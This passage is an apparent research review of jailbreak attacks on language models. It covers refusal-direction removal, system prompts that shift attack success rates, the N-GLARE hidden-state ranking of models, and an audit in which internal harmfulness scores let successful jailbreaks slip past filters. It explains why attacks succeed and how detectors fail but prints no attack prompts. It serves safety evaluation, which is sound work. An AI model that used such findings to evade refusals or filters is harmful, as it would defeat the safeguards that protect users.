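Some researchers infer that a model is fragile if its refusals depend on one or a few directions. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) concludes that safety is fragile when it relies on a single signal, and Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links dependence on a few directions to repetitive refusals in the training data. But both works are about attackers who edit a model's activations or weights. An attacker who can only write prompts cannot delete a direction and has to find text that changes the model's activations.

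Some prompt jailbreaks appear to work by suppressing the same feature that editing removes. Arditi and colleagues found that adding a jailbreak string to 128 harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, while random strings of the same length did not. They tested only one such string on one model. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized strings to suppress one of their independent directions, and adding these to prompts jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites further evidence that many prompt jailbreaks work this way.

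Projections onto the refusal direction can also help explain which attacks work on a given model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a suffix was more likely to work on new requests if it pushed activations further away from refusal. Changes perpendicular to the refusal direction also mattered, so the projection misses part of the effect.

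Comparing models is harder, because the same geometric property can have opposite implications for the two kinds of attack. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that models use the same refusal direction in many languages but separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly in some of them, and it identifies this as a key reason why jailbreaks work better in those languages. By contrast, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, reduce the separation on purpose to defend against editing. They define it as

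(difference between the two mean projections)² / (sum of the two variances)

They train the model to lower this number while keeping its usual refusals and answers. If the two groups overlap along the refusal direction, an attacker who estimates that direction by subtraction learns less about what controls refusal. On average, this defence ranked above six others on all eight models they tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. But four of the five attacks edit the weights, and the other forces the model to continue from an opening that agrees to help. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary jailbreak prompts. Low separation could indicate weakness against translated requests but strength against weight editing.

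Testing the inference properly would need a geometric measure and a prompt-based ASR for many models. Arditi and colleagues provide a rough version for three Llama 2 and three Qwen models, using the ASR from removing the refusal direction instead of a geometric measure. When they kept each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), this ASR was 4% to 23% on the Llama models and 78% to 84% on the Qwen models. PAIR's ASR was 8% to 15% on Llama and 52% to 58% on Qwen. The Spearman correlation between the two ASRs is about 0.7, but it comes almost entirely from the difference between the two model families.

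An attacker with the weights can also leave out the system prompt. Without it, editing had an ASR of 61% to 80% on Llama 2, close to the 75% to 79% on Qwen, and the correlation between its ASR and the same PAIR results dropped to about 0.1. This comparison is imperfect because the PAIR tests kept the system prompt, but it shows that a model can resist prompts fairly well in normal use and still be easy to break by editing.

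Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a similar mismatch. After they removed each model's own refusal direction, plain harmful requests had an ASR of 50.0% on Mistral 7B and 50.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. But a prompt attack meant to dictate how the answer begins had an ASR of 98% on Mistral and 25% on Llama.

The closest test of the geometry itself comes from Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating good answers, by imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and by learning to prefer good answers over bad ones. They then measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, relative to the typical size of the activations there. With reasoning, the length rose gradually through the layers in Llama and Qwen, while the other two methods produced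 a peak in the middle layers. If concentrated refusal made models easier to jailbreak, the models trained with reasoning should have had the lowest ASR. On 2,000 jailbreak prompts, they did not:

| Model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

On a smaller test of 420 prompts, training with reasoning did reduce the ASR compared with plain imitation, from 34.3% to 6.7% on Llama, but preference training had the lowest ASR there too. The comparison has weaknesses, because preference training used different examples and made Gemma refuse 31.6% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, compared with 0.8% after training with reasoning. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem did not compute a correlation between geometry and ASR, and nine models from three families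 would be too few to settle whether the two are related. Their results are evidence against a simple rule that spread-out refusal is stronger, but a more complicated relationship is still possible.

### Comparing directions between models

Researchers can't reliably predict a new model's weaknesses by directly comparing its refusal direction with that of a model they have already tested, because the coordinates of two separately trained models have no common meaning. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones, and it is meaningful only within a single model. If a second toy model does the same calculations as the first with its axes turned by 90 degrees, its refusal direction is (−0.8, 0.6). This has a cosine similarity of 0 with the first model's direction, (0.6, 0.8), even though both directions do the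 same job.

To correct for this, researchers can run both models on the same prompts and fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. But a flexible map can construct the second model's refusal direction even if the two models represent refusal differently, so a high similarity after mapping is weak evidence that they share a refusal direction.

Bosco and Srinivasan instead tested behaviour by mapping the refusal direction of Llama 3.1 8B into Falcon-Mamba, a model with a very different design, and removing it there. This raised the ASR on plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 36.5%, close to the 41.5% from removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. Removing a random direction, mapped the same way but with no overlap with the refusal direction, left the ASR at 9.0%. A stricter map that could only rotate the activations also worked. This is good evidence that the two models represent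 refusal in a similar way. But they differ greatly in how well they resist prompts, so a shared refusal direction does not imply similar susceptibility.

### One model, many attack success rates

A single model's ASR can change greatly even when the attack stays the same. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with three attacks on 50 harmful requests. They created the attack prompts once, under each model's default settings, and then changed only the system prompt. Five alternative system prompts each described a personality, such as an organized and cautious person or an anxious one. None mentioned safety rules, and without an attack the ASR was 0% under all of them.

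In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the ASR above its default level. The table shows four of the models under LAA, an attack that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens:

| System prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 14% | 88% | 90% |
| Open | 14% | 38% | 84% | 82% |
| Conscientious | 58% | 14% | 76% | 86% |
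| Extraverted | 16% | 18% | 80% | 38% |
| Agreeable | 10% | 6% | 72% | 52% |
| Neurotic | 44% | 22% | 72% | 72% |

The largest increase in ASR was from 2% to 58%, on Llama 2 7B with the conscientious personality. Some decreases were almost as large. The agreeable personality cut the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2% under AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts written by people. No personality consistently raised or lowered the ASR. For example, the conscientious one left AutoDAN's ASR on Llama 2 7B unchanged at 16%.

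Ordinary role prompts had similar effects. Park and colleagues tested 15 that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a data analyst or a philosophy tutor. With these prompts, the attack success rate of LAA on Llama 2 13B ranged from 4% to 64%. All 15 raised the rate on Llama 2 7B, to between 10% and 86%.

Each of the 50 requests accounts for 2 percentage points, so the small differences in the table may be noise. The largest difference is not noise, since the ASR of Llama 2 7B still rose from 1.5% to 53.9% on 520 requests. But it may be specific to the benchmark, because the same model stayed at 0% under all six system prompts on two other sets of harmful requests, although the judge in those tests only checked for refusal phrases. The main tests also generated answers without randomness. At a higher randomness setting, the default ASR of Llama 2 7B under LAA was 20% instead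 of 2%, and the gaps between system prompts narrowed.

The prompt's exact wording also mattered. On Llama 2 13B, the original agreeable prompt lowered the ASR from the default 14% to 6%, but ten rewordings of it raised the ASR to an average of 18.4%.

Park and colleagues then tested whether activations could predict these outcomes. They used Llama 2 13B, the LAA attack and the same 50 requests under six system prompts, which gave 300 attempts. They recorded each attempt's activations at the last token before the answer and trained a probe on them to separate successes from failures. Its AUROC on held-out attempts was 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. The probe's average score for each system prompt had a correlation of 0.94 with that prompt's ASR. On Llama 2 7B, a probe trained the same way had an AUROC of 0.908.

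These results are strong, but the task was narrow, since the probe learned from 300 attacks whose outcomes were already known. Each request appeared under six system prompts, and Park and colleagues do not report keeping all six versions of a request on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probe may have partly learned which requests were easy to jailbreak. When they trained it on the personality prompts and tested it on the job descriptions, the AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation with ASR to 0.61. They also did not show that the direction the probe learned causes refusal.

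Such a probe could still save work. A company that has already attacked its model could use it to guess which of several hundred system prompts to test fully, without generating and judging answers for each. But the probe would need the attack prompts, and the study doesn't show that it would work on a different attack.

The changes in ASR are a more basic problem for giving a model a single susceptibility number. Llama 2 7B had the same weights when its ASR was 2% and when it was 58%, so no measure computed from the weights alone could match both figures. The ranking of models also changed, since Llama 2 7B looked safer than Llama 2 13B by default but was much easier to jailbreak with the conscientious prompt. A measure based on activations can account for context, but only if researchers include that context when they compute it. That context includes the required answer format, since *Forcing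 a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that changing only the format shifts how strongly a question registers on the refusal direction.

Park and colleagues suggest reporting a second number for stability, equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the ASR across system prompts. Under LAA, it is 0.881 for Llama 3 8B and 0.621 for Llama 3.1 8B, although their default ASRs are almost equal. A model that is consistently unsafe also scores high. Vicuna 7B scores 0.977 because LAA succeeds at least 94% of the time under every system prompt. The number also depends on which system prompts the testers choose, and Park and colleagues leave open which ones would best represent real use. A prediction of ASR therefore has to specify the system prompt or range of system prompts, as well as the model and the attack.

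## N-GLARE: ranking forty models by their hidden states

Refusal directions from separately trained models are hard to compare, so Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, measure differences within each model in how it processes ordinary conversations, jailbreaks and refusals. They then rank models by these differences. They report that their ranking of more than 40 open models closely matches a ranking from red-teaming, while using under 1% of the tokens. If this result holds, a developer could learn how a new model compares with others without attacking it or reading its answers.

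### Recording a conversation as a path

The method uses four sets of conversations. The benign set contains ordinary conversations, and the jailbreak set contains stored attacks, often spread over several turns. The ideal-refusal set keeps the user messages from the jailbreak set but replaces the assistant's answers with a fixed refusal. In the plain-request set, the user repeatedly states the harmful aim of a jailbreak without disguising it.

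Lin and colleagues feed each conversation to the model and record the last token's activations at every layer just before each point where the assistant would answer. They then average the activations within three groups of layers (lower, middle and upper). A conversation with six such points produces six vectors per group, which form a path through activation space. For a single prompt, which has no turns, they feed the model longer and longer portions of the prompt to produce a similar path.

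Because conversations differ in length, Lin and colleagues locate each point by its progress, which is the distance along the path to that point divided by the path's total length. If the distances between four consecutive points are 2, 3 and 5, their progress values are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

### Measuring the angle

Next, they find the few directions along which the benign activations vary most, using a standard method called principal component analysis. These directions define a flat region, the benign subspace. For any activation h, the residual r(h) is the arrow from the nearest point in this region to h. The method then measures the angle θ between the residual and the path's next movement:

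cos θ = (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) · r(hₜ) / (|hₜ₊₁ − hₜ| |r(hₜ)|)

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the benign subspace is the horizontal axis. The nearest benign point to (3, 2) is (3, 0), so the residual points straight up. If the path then moves to (4, 3), the angle between that step and the residual is 45 degrees, and the conversation is moving away from ordinary behaviour. If it moves to (4, 2), the angle is 90 degrees and the distance from the benign subspace stays the same. If it moves to (4, 1), the angle is 135 degrees and the conversation is returning towards the benign subspace.

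Lin and colleagues also describe rescaling the activations so that every benign direction counts equally, but their formula for the angle does not use the rescaled values. Anyone reproducing the method would have to choose which version to use.

### Comparing the angles

Each path now consists of a series of angles. Lin and colleagues divide progress into slices and compare the angles from two sets of conversations within each slice, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

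JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose 20% of the benign angles in a slice are below 90 degrees, compared with 60% of the jailbreak angles. If the calculation uses only two bins, below and above 90 degrees, the average distribution is 40% and 60%, and the divergence is about 0.12. If 90% of the jailbreak angles were below 90 degrees, the divergence would be about 0.40.

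Lin and colleagues add the divergences over all slices and average the result over the three layer groups to get a score they call Jensen-Shannon separability (JSS). They interpret a high JSS between jailbreak and benign conversations as a sign that the model detects the attack, and a high JSS between jailbreaks and ideal refusals as a sign that it distinguishes complying with an attack from blocking it.

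Some of the evidence in N-GLARE supports this interpretation. Of three versions of Qwen3 4B, the one with extra safety training showed greater separation of both kinds than the base version or the one with its safety training removed. N-GLARE also measured the probability models gave to words typical of refusals as a jailbreak progressed. This probability and the separability between jailbreaks and ideal refusals both rose in the middle of the attack and fell towards the end, with correlations of 0.70, 0.56 and 0.54 in the three layer groups.

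Lin and colleagues also trained a small classifier to distinguish the start, middle and end of a jailbreak using the model's activations. It scored 0.85 to 0.97 on Llama models with safety training, but about 0.33 on every pair of stages for models with that training removed. They do not say what statistic these scores are. If they are accuracies, 0.33 is worse than guessing between two stages, so the drop may partly reflect a problem with the classifier.

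### One score from two ratios

Lin and colleagues rank models by combining two ratios. In the formulas below, J stands for jailbreak, B for benign, P for plain request and R for ideal refusal.

attack ratio = JSS(J, B) / JSS(P, B)

stability ratio = minimum of JSS(J, R) over the slices / maximum of JSS(J, R) over the slices

score = 0.5 × attack ratio + 0.5 × stability ratio

The attack ratio is high if disguised requests stand out from ordinary conversation about as much as undisguised ones do. The stability ratio falls if the model separates complying from refusing in the middle of an attack but not at the end. For example, if JSS(J, B) is 1.2 and JSS(P, B) is 3.0, the attack ratio is 0.4. If the separability between complying and refusing varies between 0.15 and 0.25, the stability ratio is 0.6, and the score is 0.5.

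Ratios make sense for comparing models because raw divergences may not mean the same thing in each, but they discard the size of the separation. If jailbreaks and plain harmful requests both have a separability of only 0.5 from benign conversation, the attack ratio is 1. In a model where the values are 2 for jailbreaks and 4 for plain requests, the ratio is 0.5, although that model separates both much more clearly. A model can therefore score well with weak separation between harmful and benign conversation, if the separation is equally weak for all kinds of harm. The attack ratio can also exceed 1, while the stability ratio cannot, so equal weights do not guarantee equal influence on the score.

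### Agreement with red-teaming

Lin and colleagues compared their ranking with the results of 21 test protocols containing more than 7,000 cases. These were 20 attacks, including PAIR and AutoDAN, and a test with no attack. They combined each model's results into one average safety score and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

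A τ of 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree. Lin and colleagues plot τ in charts but do not state its values in the text. They describe a "near-perfect correspondence within focused model subsets" and say that agreement decreases mildly as they add models but stays high and statistically significant. They do not explain how they chose the subsets, which matters because agreement will be higher in some subsets than in others by chance.

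The first version of the paper includes a table with two ratios and an overall safety score for each of 36 models. For the seven Qwen 2.5 models and four well-known Llama models, averaging the two ratios gives these results:

| Model | Average of the two ratios | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.375 | 44.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.489 | 52.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.373 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.488 | 55.2 |
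| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.432 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.499 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.590 | 79.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.566 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.082 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.162 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.618 | 59.4 |

Among the Qwen models, 17 of the 21 pairs are in the same order in both columns, which gives a τ of 0.62. With the Llama models included, 34 of 55 pairs are in the same order, and τ falls to 0.24. Llama 3 8B causes almost half of the disagreements because it has the highest safety score of the eleven models but the lowest average ratio. For the other ten models, τ is 0.51.

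This check is rough, because it covers fewer than a third of the models and assumes that the published columns are the quantities Lin and colleagues compared. It doesn't refute their result, but it suggests that the method may work much better within a family of similar models than between families, and a drop from 0.62 to 0.24 would be more than mild.

The choice of conversations also affects the ranking. When Lin and colleagues ranked models by separability using four different sets of jailbreak conversations, the average τ between the rankings was 0.54. This means about 23% of model pairs changed order between sets, or roughly ten of the 45 pairs among ten models. Changing the source of the benign conversations had about the same effect, with an average τ of 0.52. Lin and colleagues consider the rankings stable, and the rankings are clearly far from random, but rankings that differ this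 much cannot all closely match the same red-teaming ranking.

### When the score was chosen

Lin and colleagues say their experiment aimed to derive safety indicators from separability and to check them against red-teaming. They do not say that they fixed the score before seeing the red-teaming results. Equal weights are a natural choice and less worrying than weights fitted to the results, but the method produces many quantities that could have gone into a score, including versions that use only the first 40% of each path. If researchers try several combinations and keep the one that agrees best with red-teaming, the measured agreement will be too high.

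N-GLARE also reports no test on held-out models or attack families. Such a test would fix the formula, compute the score from some kinds of attack, and compare it with success rates on kinds absent from the stored conversations. Suitable data exist, such as the 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods that Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected to train probes that predict whether an attempt will succeed. N-GLARE appears to have no published replication, so it is unclear how well the ranking would hold up for new models or attacks.

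### An average as the yardstick

Even a ranking that perfectly matched the red-teaming one could miss a serious weakness, because the red-teaming ranking is based on an average over 21 tests. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B have almost the same overall safety score, at 80.0 and 79.4. But on an attack listed as Adaptive, Llama scored 80.3 and Qwen 10.8, while on another, called DRA, Llama scored 20.8 and Qwen 83.1. Their positions in the ranking don't show which attacks each model is vulnerable to. The average also doesn't cover attacks outside the 21 tests.

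The red-teaming scores also depend on the judge, a problem that *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found in automated scanners too. Lin and colleagues report no comparison with a second judge, so the judge's errors could explain some of the agreement or disagreement.

Two models with the same attack success rate can also differ in how close they came to failing. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (October 2026), Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues tested four models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. For each request, they built a tree of possible continuations up to a limited length, rather than sampling one answer. They had a judge label the end of each branch, then calculated the total probability of reaching a harmful ending. This probability differed between models with the same attack success rate. A method like N-GLARE might also detect such differences, but if its results were checked against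 average safety scores, that could count as an error.

### The attacks that remain, and their cost

N-GLARE works without generating or judging answers, but it still needs jailbreak conversations as input. The same stored collection can be used for any number of models, but it becomes outdated as attackers invent new techniques.

Because the conversations are stored, the model reads assistant answers that it did not write. In a stored five-turn attack, for example, the assistant might cooperate from the start, whereas a strict model would have refused in the first turn and forced the attacker to try something else. N-GLARE measures how the model processes a conversation in which it has apparently already cooperated. This may reveal something useful about the model, but it does not directly measure how easily an attacker could get the model to cooperate.

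The reported difference in token use between N-GLARE and red-teaming comes mostly from counting the tokens that models write but not the ones they read. Lin and colleagues count each N-GLARE pass through the model as one token, although the model reads a whole conversation in that pass. For red-teaming, they count every token that the attacking model, the tested model and the judge write. If these three wrote 100, 300 and 100 tokens per turn, red-teaming would count as 500 tokens per turn and N-GLARE as one, or 0.2% of that.

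N-GLARE probably still saves a lot of time. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time, and N-GLARE needs no other models to invent attacks or judge the results. Lin and colleagues report a runtime below 1% of red-teaming's. That figure excludes the time for fitting the benign subspace and comparing the angles, which they say is much shorter than the time for generating text.

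Outsiders can use the method only on models with open weights. A company could apply it to its own closed models, but it could not rank them against a competitor's closed models without that competitor's help. The models in the table are fairly small and old by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters.

### Warnings during training

Lin and colleagues' strongest argument for fast checks concerns training. A developer may produce many versions of a model in a week, and attacking each one thoroughly would take too long. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. A fast measure that could compare versions of one model would be valuable here even if it ranked unrelated models poorly.

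To test this use, Lin and colleagues trained copies of one model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour one kind over another. Some copies learned to prefer safe answers and others harmful ones. The researchers also varied which parts of the model they trained and how many trainable parameters they used. During training, they tracked separability, as well as the share of answers with typical refusal phrases and the share that a separate model, Qwen3Guard, labelled unsafe.

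When models were trained towards safe answers, the separability between jailbreaks and ideal refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74% of cases, with a median lead of 4.4 steps. The separability between jailbreaks and benign conversations changed first in 64% of cases, with a median lead of 1.4 steps. When models were trained towards harmful answers, separability changed before behaviour in about 76% of runs. Lin and colleagues conclude that separability is a robust early warning of declining safety.

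The results for unsafe answers are much weaker. The separability between jailbreaks and ideal refusals changed before the unsafe rate in 45% of cases and after it in 48%, about what one would expect if neither led the other. With the other measure of separability, the median lead was only 0.6 steps. Separability therefore gave almost no advance notice of harmful answers, which are a developer's main concern. The figures of 74% and 4.4 steps also come from training that made the model safer, so they are only indirect evidence that separability would change before safety declines.

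Separability may also change before the refusal rate simply because it varies continuously. A model's chance of refusing can fall from 95% to 60% while its most likely answer is still a refusal, and any continuous measure could detect that fall before the refusals disappear. The probability of typical refusal words is a much simpler measure of this kind, and Lin and colleagues had already calculated it for their earlier test. They do not report whether separability gives an earlier warning than this probability does.

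The paper also does not report the false alarm rate, meaning how often separability drops without a later change in behaviour, so a developer cannot tell how many extra tests the warnings would trigger. Even so, a developer risks little by using a measure that takes little compute to decide which versions to attack first, as long as they still attack the version they plan to release.

### Other ways to score a whole model

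Several other groups have proposed scores for whole models. *GRE Score* (2026) generates synthetic text and measures the margin in a model's refusal scores. This avoids one of N-GLARE's main limitations, its need for stored attacks. *GRE Score* reports a ranking of eight models consistent with one based on attacks, but this is modest evidence because eight models provide only 28 pairs to compare.

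*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) disturbs a model's hidden states and tracks how the likelihood of its answers changes. This tests how easily the model's behaviour shifts, whereas N-GLARE only observes the states that stored conversations produce. But prompts alone may be unable to cause these disturbances. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for comparing how models, including versions of one model compressed to different degrees, recognise danger.

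Attacks that need little compute are a simpler alternative, and any score based on activations should have to outperform them. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between the success of such attacks, including plainly worded harmful requests, and the success of a set of attacks that needs much more compute. Lin and colleagues included plain harmful requests in their red-teaming, but they do not report how well that test alone would have ranked the models.

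## An audit of harmfulness scores: the successful attacks ranked lowest

N-GLARE treats a clear internal separation between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations as a sign of safety. Many tools that score single prompts rest on a similar assumption. Their developers show that a score computed from a model's internals separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and users may then expect the score to catch successful jailbreaks. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* and found that their score ranked successful jailbreaks below failed ones.

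### Intent and outcome

Harmful intent is a property of the prompt, so a request for help smuggling weapons is harmful whichever model receives it. Whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends on the model, how it generates its answer and the judge. Luo and colleagues sent the same 100 disguised harmful requests to three small models, and the judge marked 27 answers from Llama 3.1 8B as harmful, 70 from Mistral 7B and 10 from Qwen 2.5 7B. A score that depends only on the prompt would be the same for all three models, so it could not predict these differences.

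The result also depended on the judge. Best-of-N is an attack that tries many variations of a prompt until one works. Its attack success rate on Llama was 94% when judged by Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe text, but 26% when judged by Qwen3 14B with written instructions. Judges can disagree because, as Mu points out, an answer may contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, or fulfil it in neutral language.

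### Each request with and without a wrapper

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and prepared two versions of each, one plain and one with a wrapper, which is added text meant to keep the model from refusing. They used five wrapper families, including role-play and a claimed research purpose, and applied each to 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests. Because the harmless requests had wrappers too, a score that only detected wrappers could not separate the two groups.

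The score is based on attention. When a model processes a token, components called attention heads draw information from earlier tokens, and each head assigns its own weights to those tokens. Some existing detectors read the weights at positions that depend on the prompt. A wrapper changes the text and also moves those positions, so either the new text or the new positions could explain a change in their scores.

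To avoid this problem, Luo and colleagues inserted three artificial tokens at a fixed place before the user's message. They measured the attention from the last input token to these three, and a classifier turned the measurements from 20 attention heads into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the classifier on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails. On other BeaverTails prompts, a version of the score using all heads had an AUROC of 0.985, normally an excellent result. The models answered the original prompts without the inserted tokens, so the measurement could not affect the outcomes.

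### Low scores for the attacks that worked

Wrapping the harmful requests raised the share that Llama answered harmfully from 5% to 27%. But the score became worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, with its AUROC falling from 0.936 to 0.803.

Luo and colleagues then compared the harmfulness scores of the 27 wrapped requests that succeeded with those of the 73 that failed. The AUROC for success was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), which means the failed attack had the higher score in about 78% of the 1,971 possible pairs.

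One plausible explanation is that refusal depends partly on an internal signal that a request is harmful. Successful attacks would then tend to produce a weak signal, so a score based on it would rank them low. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that wrappers may weaken the signal and separately change whether the model complies. Wrappers cannot be the whole cause, because the five plain requests that succeeded also had low scores, with an AUROC of 0.128.

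Differences between wrapper families explain some of the reversal. Two families produced 21 of the 27 successes. If those wrappers also lower the score, successes will rank low even if the score carries no information about individual requests. When Luo and colleagues measured each score relative to others in the same family, the AUROC rose to 0.333, still clearly below 0.5. When they used only those two families, it was 0.313, but the confidence interval just reached 0.5 because there were so few cases.

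The reversal did not depend on the inserted tokens. Four other ways of reading Llama's internals had AUROCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248, including one that inserted nothing and one based on how likely the model was to begin with typical refusal words. Llama Guard's verdict on the prompt had an AUROC of 0.507, so it was almost no help in predicting which attacks would work.

Results on other models were less consistent. With scores computed from each model's own attention, the AUROC was 0.078 on Qwen, where only ten attacks succeeded, and 0.470 on Mistral, close to chance. Mistral had already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, so the wrappers could make little difference. Luo and colleagues also tried seven stronger attacks on Llama, and the AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 with Llama Guard as the judge.

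Across 23 combinations of model, attack and judge, the AUROC was clearly below 0.5 in twelve and clearly above it in none. However, the combinations share the same 200 requests, and Luo and colleagues estimate that they provide only about as much evidence as 2.5 independent tests. Also, no person checked the outcome labels in a blind audit. The results are therefore good evidence that a harmfulness score does not identify the attacks that succeed, but weaker evidence that it will usually rank them last. This makes it risky to reverse the score and use it as a predictor. Reversing it would have worked fairly well on Llama but not on Mistral, and nobody could have known this without collecting outcomes first.

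### What a filter would block

A developer might use such a score to block prompts above a threshold. Luo and colleagues set the threshold on safe BeaverTails prompts, aiming to block 5% or 10% of them by mistake, and then applied it to the 100 wrapped harmful requests:

| | 5% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts blocked in a check | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Failed attacks blocked | 42.5% (31 of 73) | 80.8% (59 of 73) |
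| Successful attacks blocked | 14.8% (4 of 27) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |
| Successful attacks let through | 23 | 19 |

At the 5% target, most of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. The requests that passed the filter had lower scores, but 35.4% of them produced harmful answers, compared with 27% of all requests before filtering.

The filter still stopped four successful attacks, about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would have stopped while blocking the same share of safe prompts. The rise to 35.4% also depends on every request in the group being harmful. When Luo and colleagues mixed in an equal number of harmless wrapped requests, the share of blocked requests that were harmful was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the filter than with random blocking.

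They also estimated why successful attacks got past the filter at the 5% target. The filter would have missed 53% of them even without a wrapper. Another 23% got through because the wrappers lowered scores in general, and the remaining 24%, or about five attacks, got through because of the reversed ranking. At the 10% target, the reversed ranking accounted for 53%.

### Training on outcomes instead

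The model's internals did contain information about whether an attack would succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention measurements, but labeled each attack by whether it had worked instead of whether the request was harmful. They repeatedly trained it on some requests and tested it on others, keeping all versions of a request together. On the wrapped harmful requests, its AUROC was 0.930. The same procedure with randomly shuffled labels gave 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

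The classifier also did well on wrappers it had not seen, with an AUROC of 0.875 when one wrapper family at a time was left out of training. If a filter based on the classifier blocked as many requests as the harmfulness filter did at the 5% target, 6.2% of the requests that passed would produce harmful answers, compared with 35.4% for the harmfulness filter. So the model's internals, read before it began to answer, gave a good indication of whether these attacks would work.

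Some of that information was available from the wrapper family alone. A predictor that used only each family's success rate had an AUROC about 0.156 lower than the classifier's, which implies a value of roughly 0.77. The classifier's advantage over this predictor also depends on the judge. Qwen3 labeled only 14 of Llama Guard's 27 successes as successful, and with Qwen3's labels the classifier's AUROC was 0.883, no longer clearly better than the family-only predictor's.

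The same procedure gave a lower AUROC of 0.725 on 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset with more varied and natural wording. A simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.651. The estimated gain from using the language model's internals was 0.077 (confidence interval 0.016 to 0.139), so it is probably real but may be small.

Like Park and colleagues' probe, this classifier needed labels from real attacks on the same model. It could therefore help a developer choose which prompts to test next, but it could not replace the first round of attacks.

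### New attack families

For this use, the classifier must work on attacks unlike those in its training data. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on their collection of attempts from 35 attack methods, a much wider range than the five wrappers. Their probes predicted success from the activations at the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. On attack methods included in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of five models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

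Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted attacks ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and accuracy on many individual attacks was worse than guessing. The best results came from Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Luo and colleagues mainly used, the mean was between 55% and 62%.

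Several differences could explain why this is so much worse than the AUROC of 0.875. Luo and colleagues used five fixed templates written in ordinary prose, while the 35 methods also included unusual spellings and prompts with many examples. A new attack that shifts all the scores up or down can also lower accuracy without changing the AUROC.

The probes may also have learned to recognise attack methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method had an ASR of 4% and the best had 40%, so knowing which method a prompt used would help to predict success, but not for a method the probe had never seen. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the model, although they accept that their probes might have missed a shared feature.

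Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more in common between attacks. They calculated the average change that each type of jailbreak made to a model's activations. Subtracting one type's change from the activations as the model ran also stopped most jailbreaks of other types. On a set of attacks that had all succeeded against Vicuna 13B, subtracting any one of these changes cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to 13% or less. Subtracting a random change of the same size left it at 66%.

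One effect these attacks share is a weaker representation of harm in the model. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal at the end of the request, which fits the low scores that Luo and colleagues found. On Vicuna 13B, Ball and colleagues' subtraction left an average ASR of 2%, but this rose to 48% when they removed the harmfulness component from the changes they subtracted. Weakening this signal therefore seems to be a large part, but not all, of how these attacks work.

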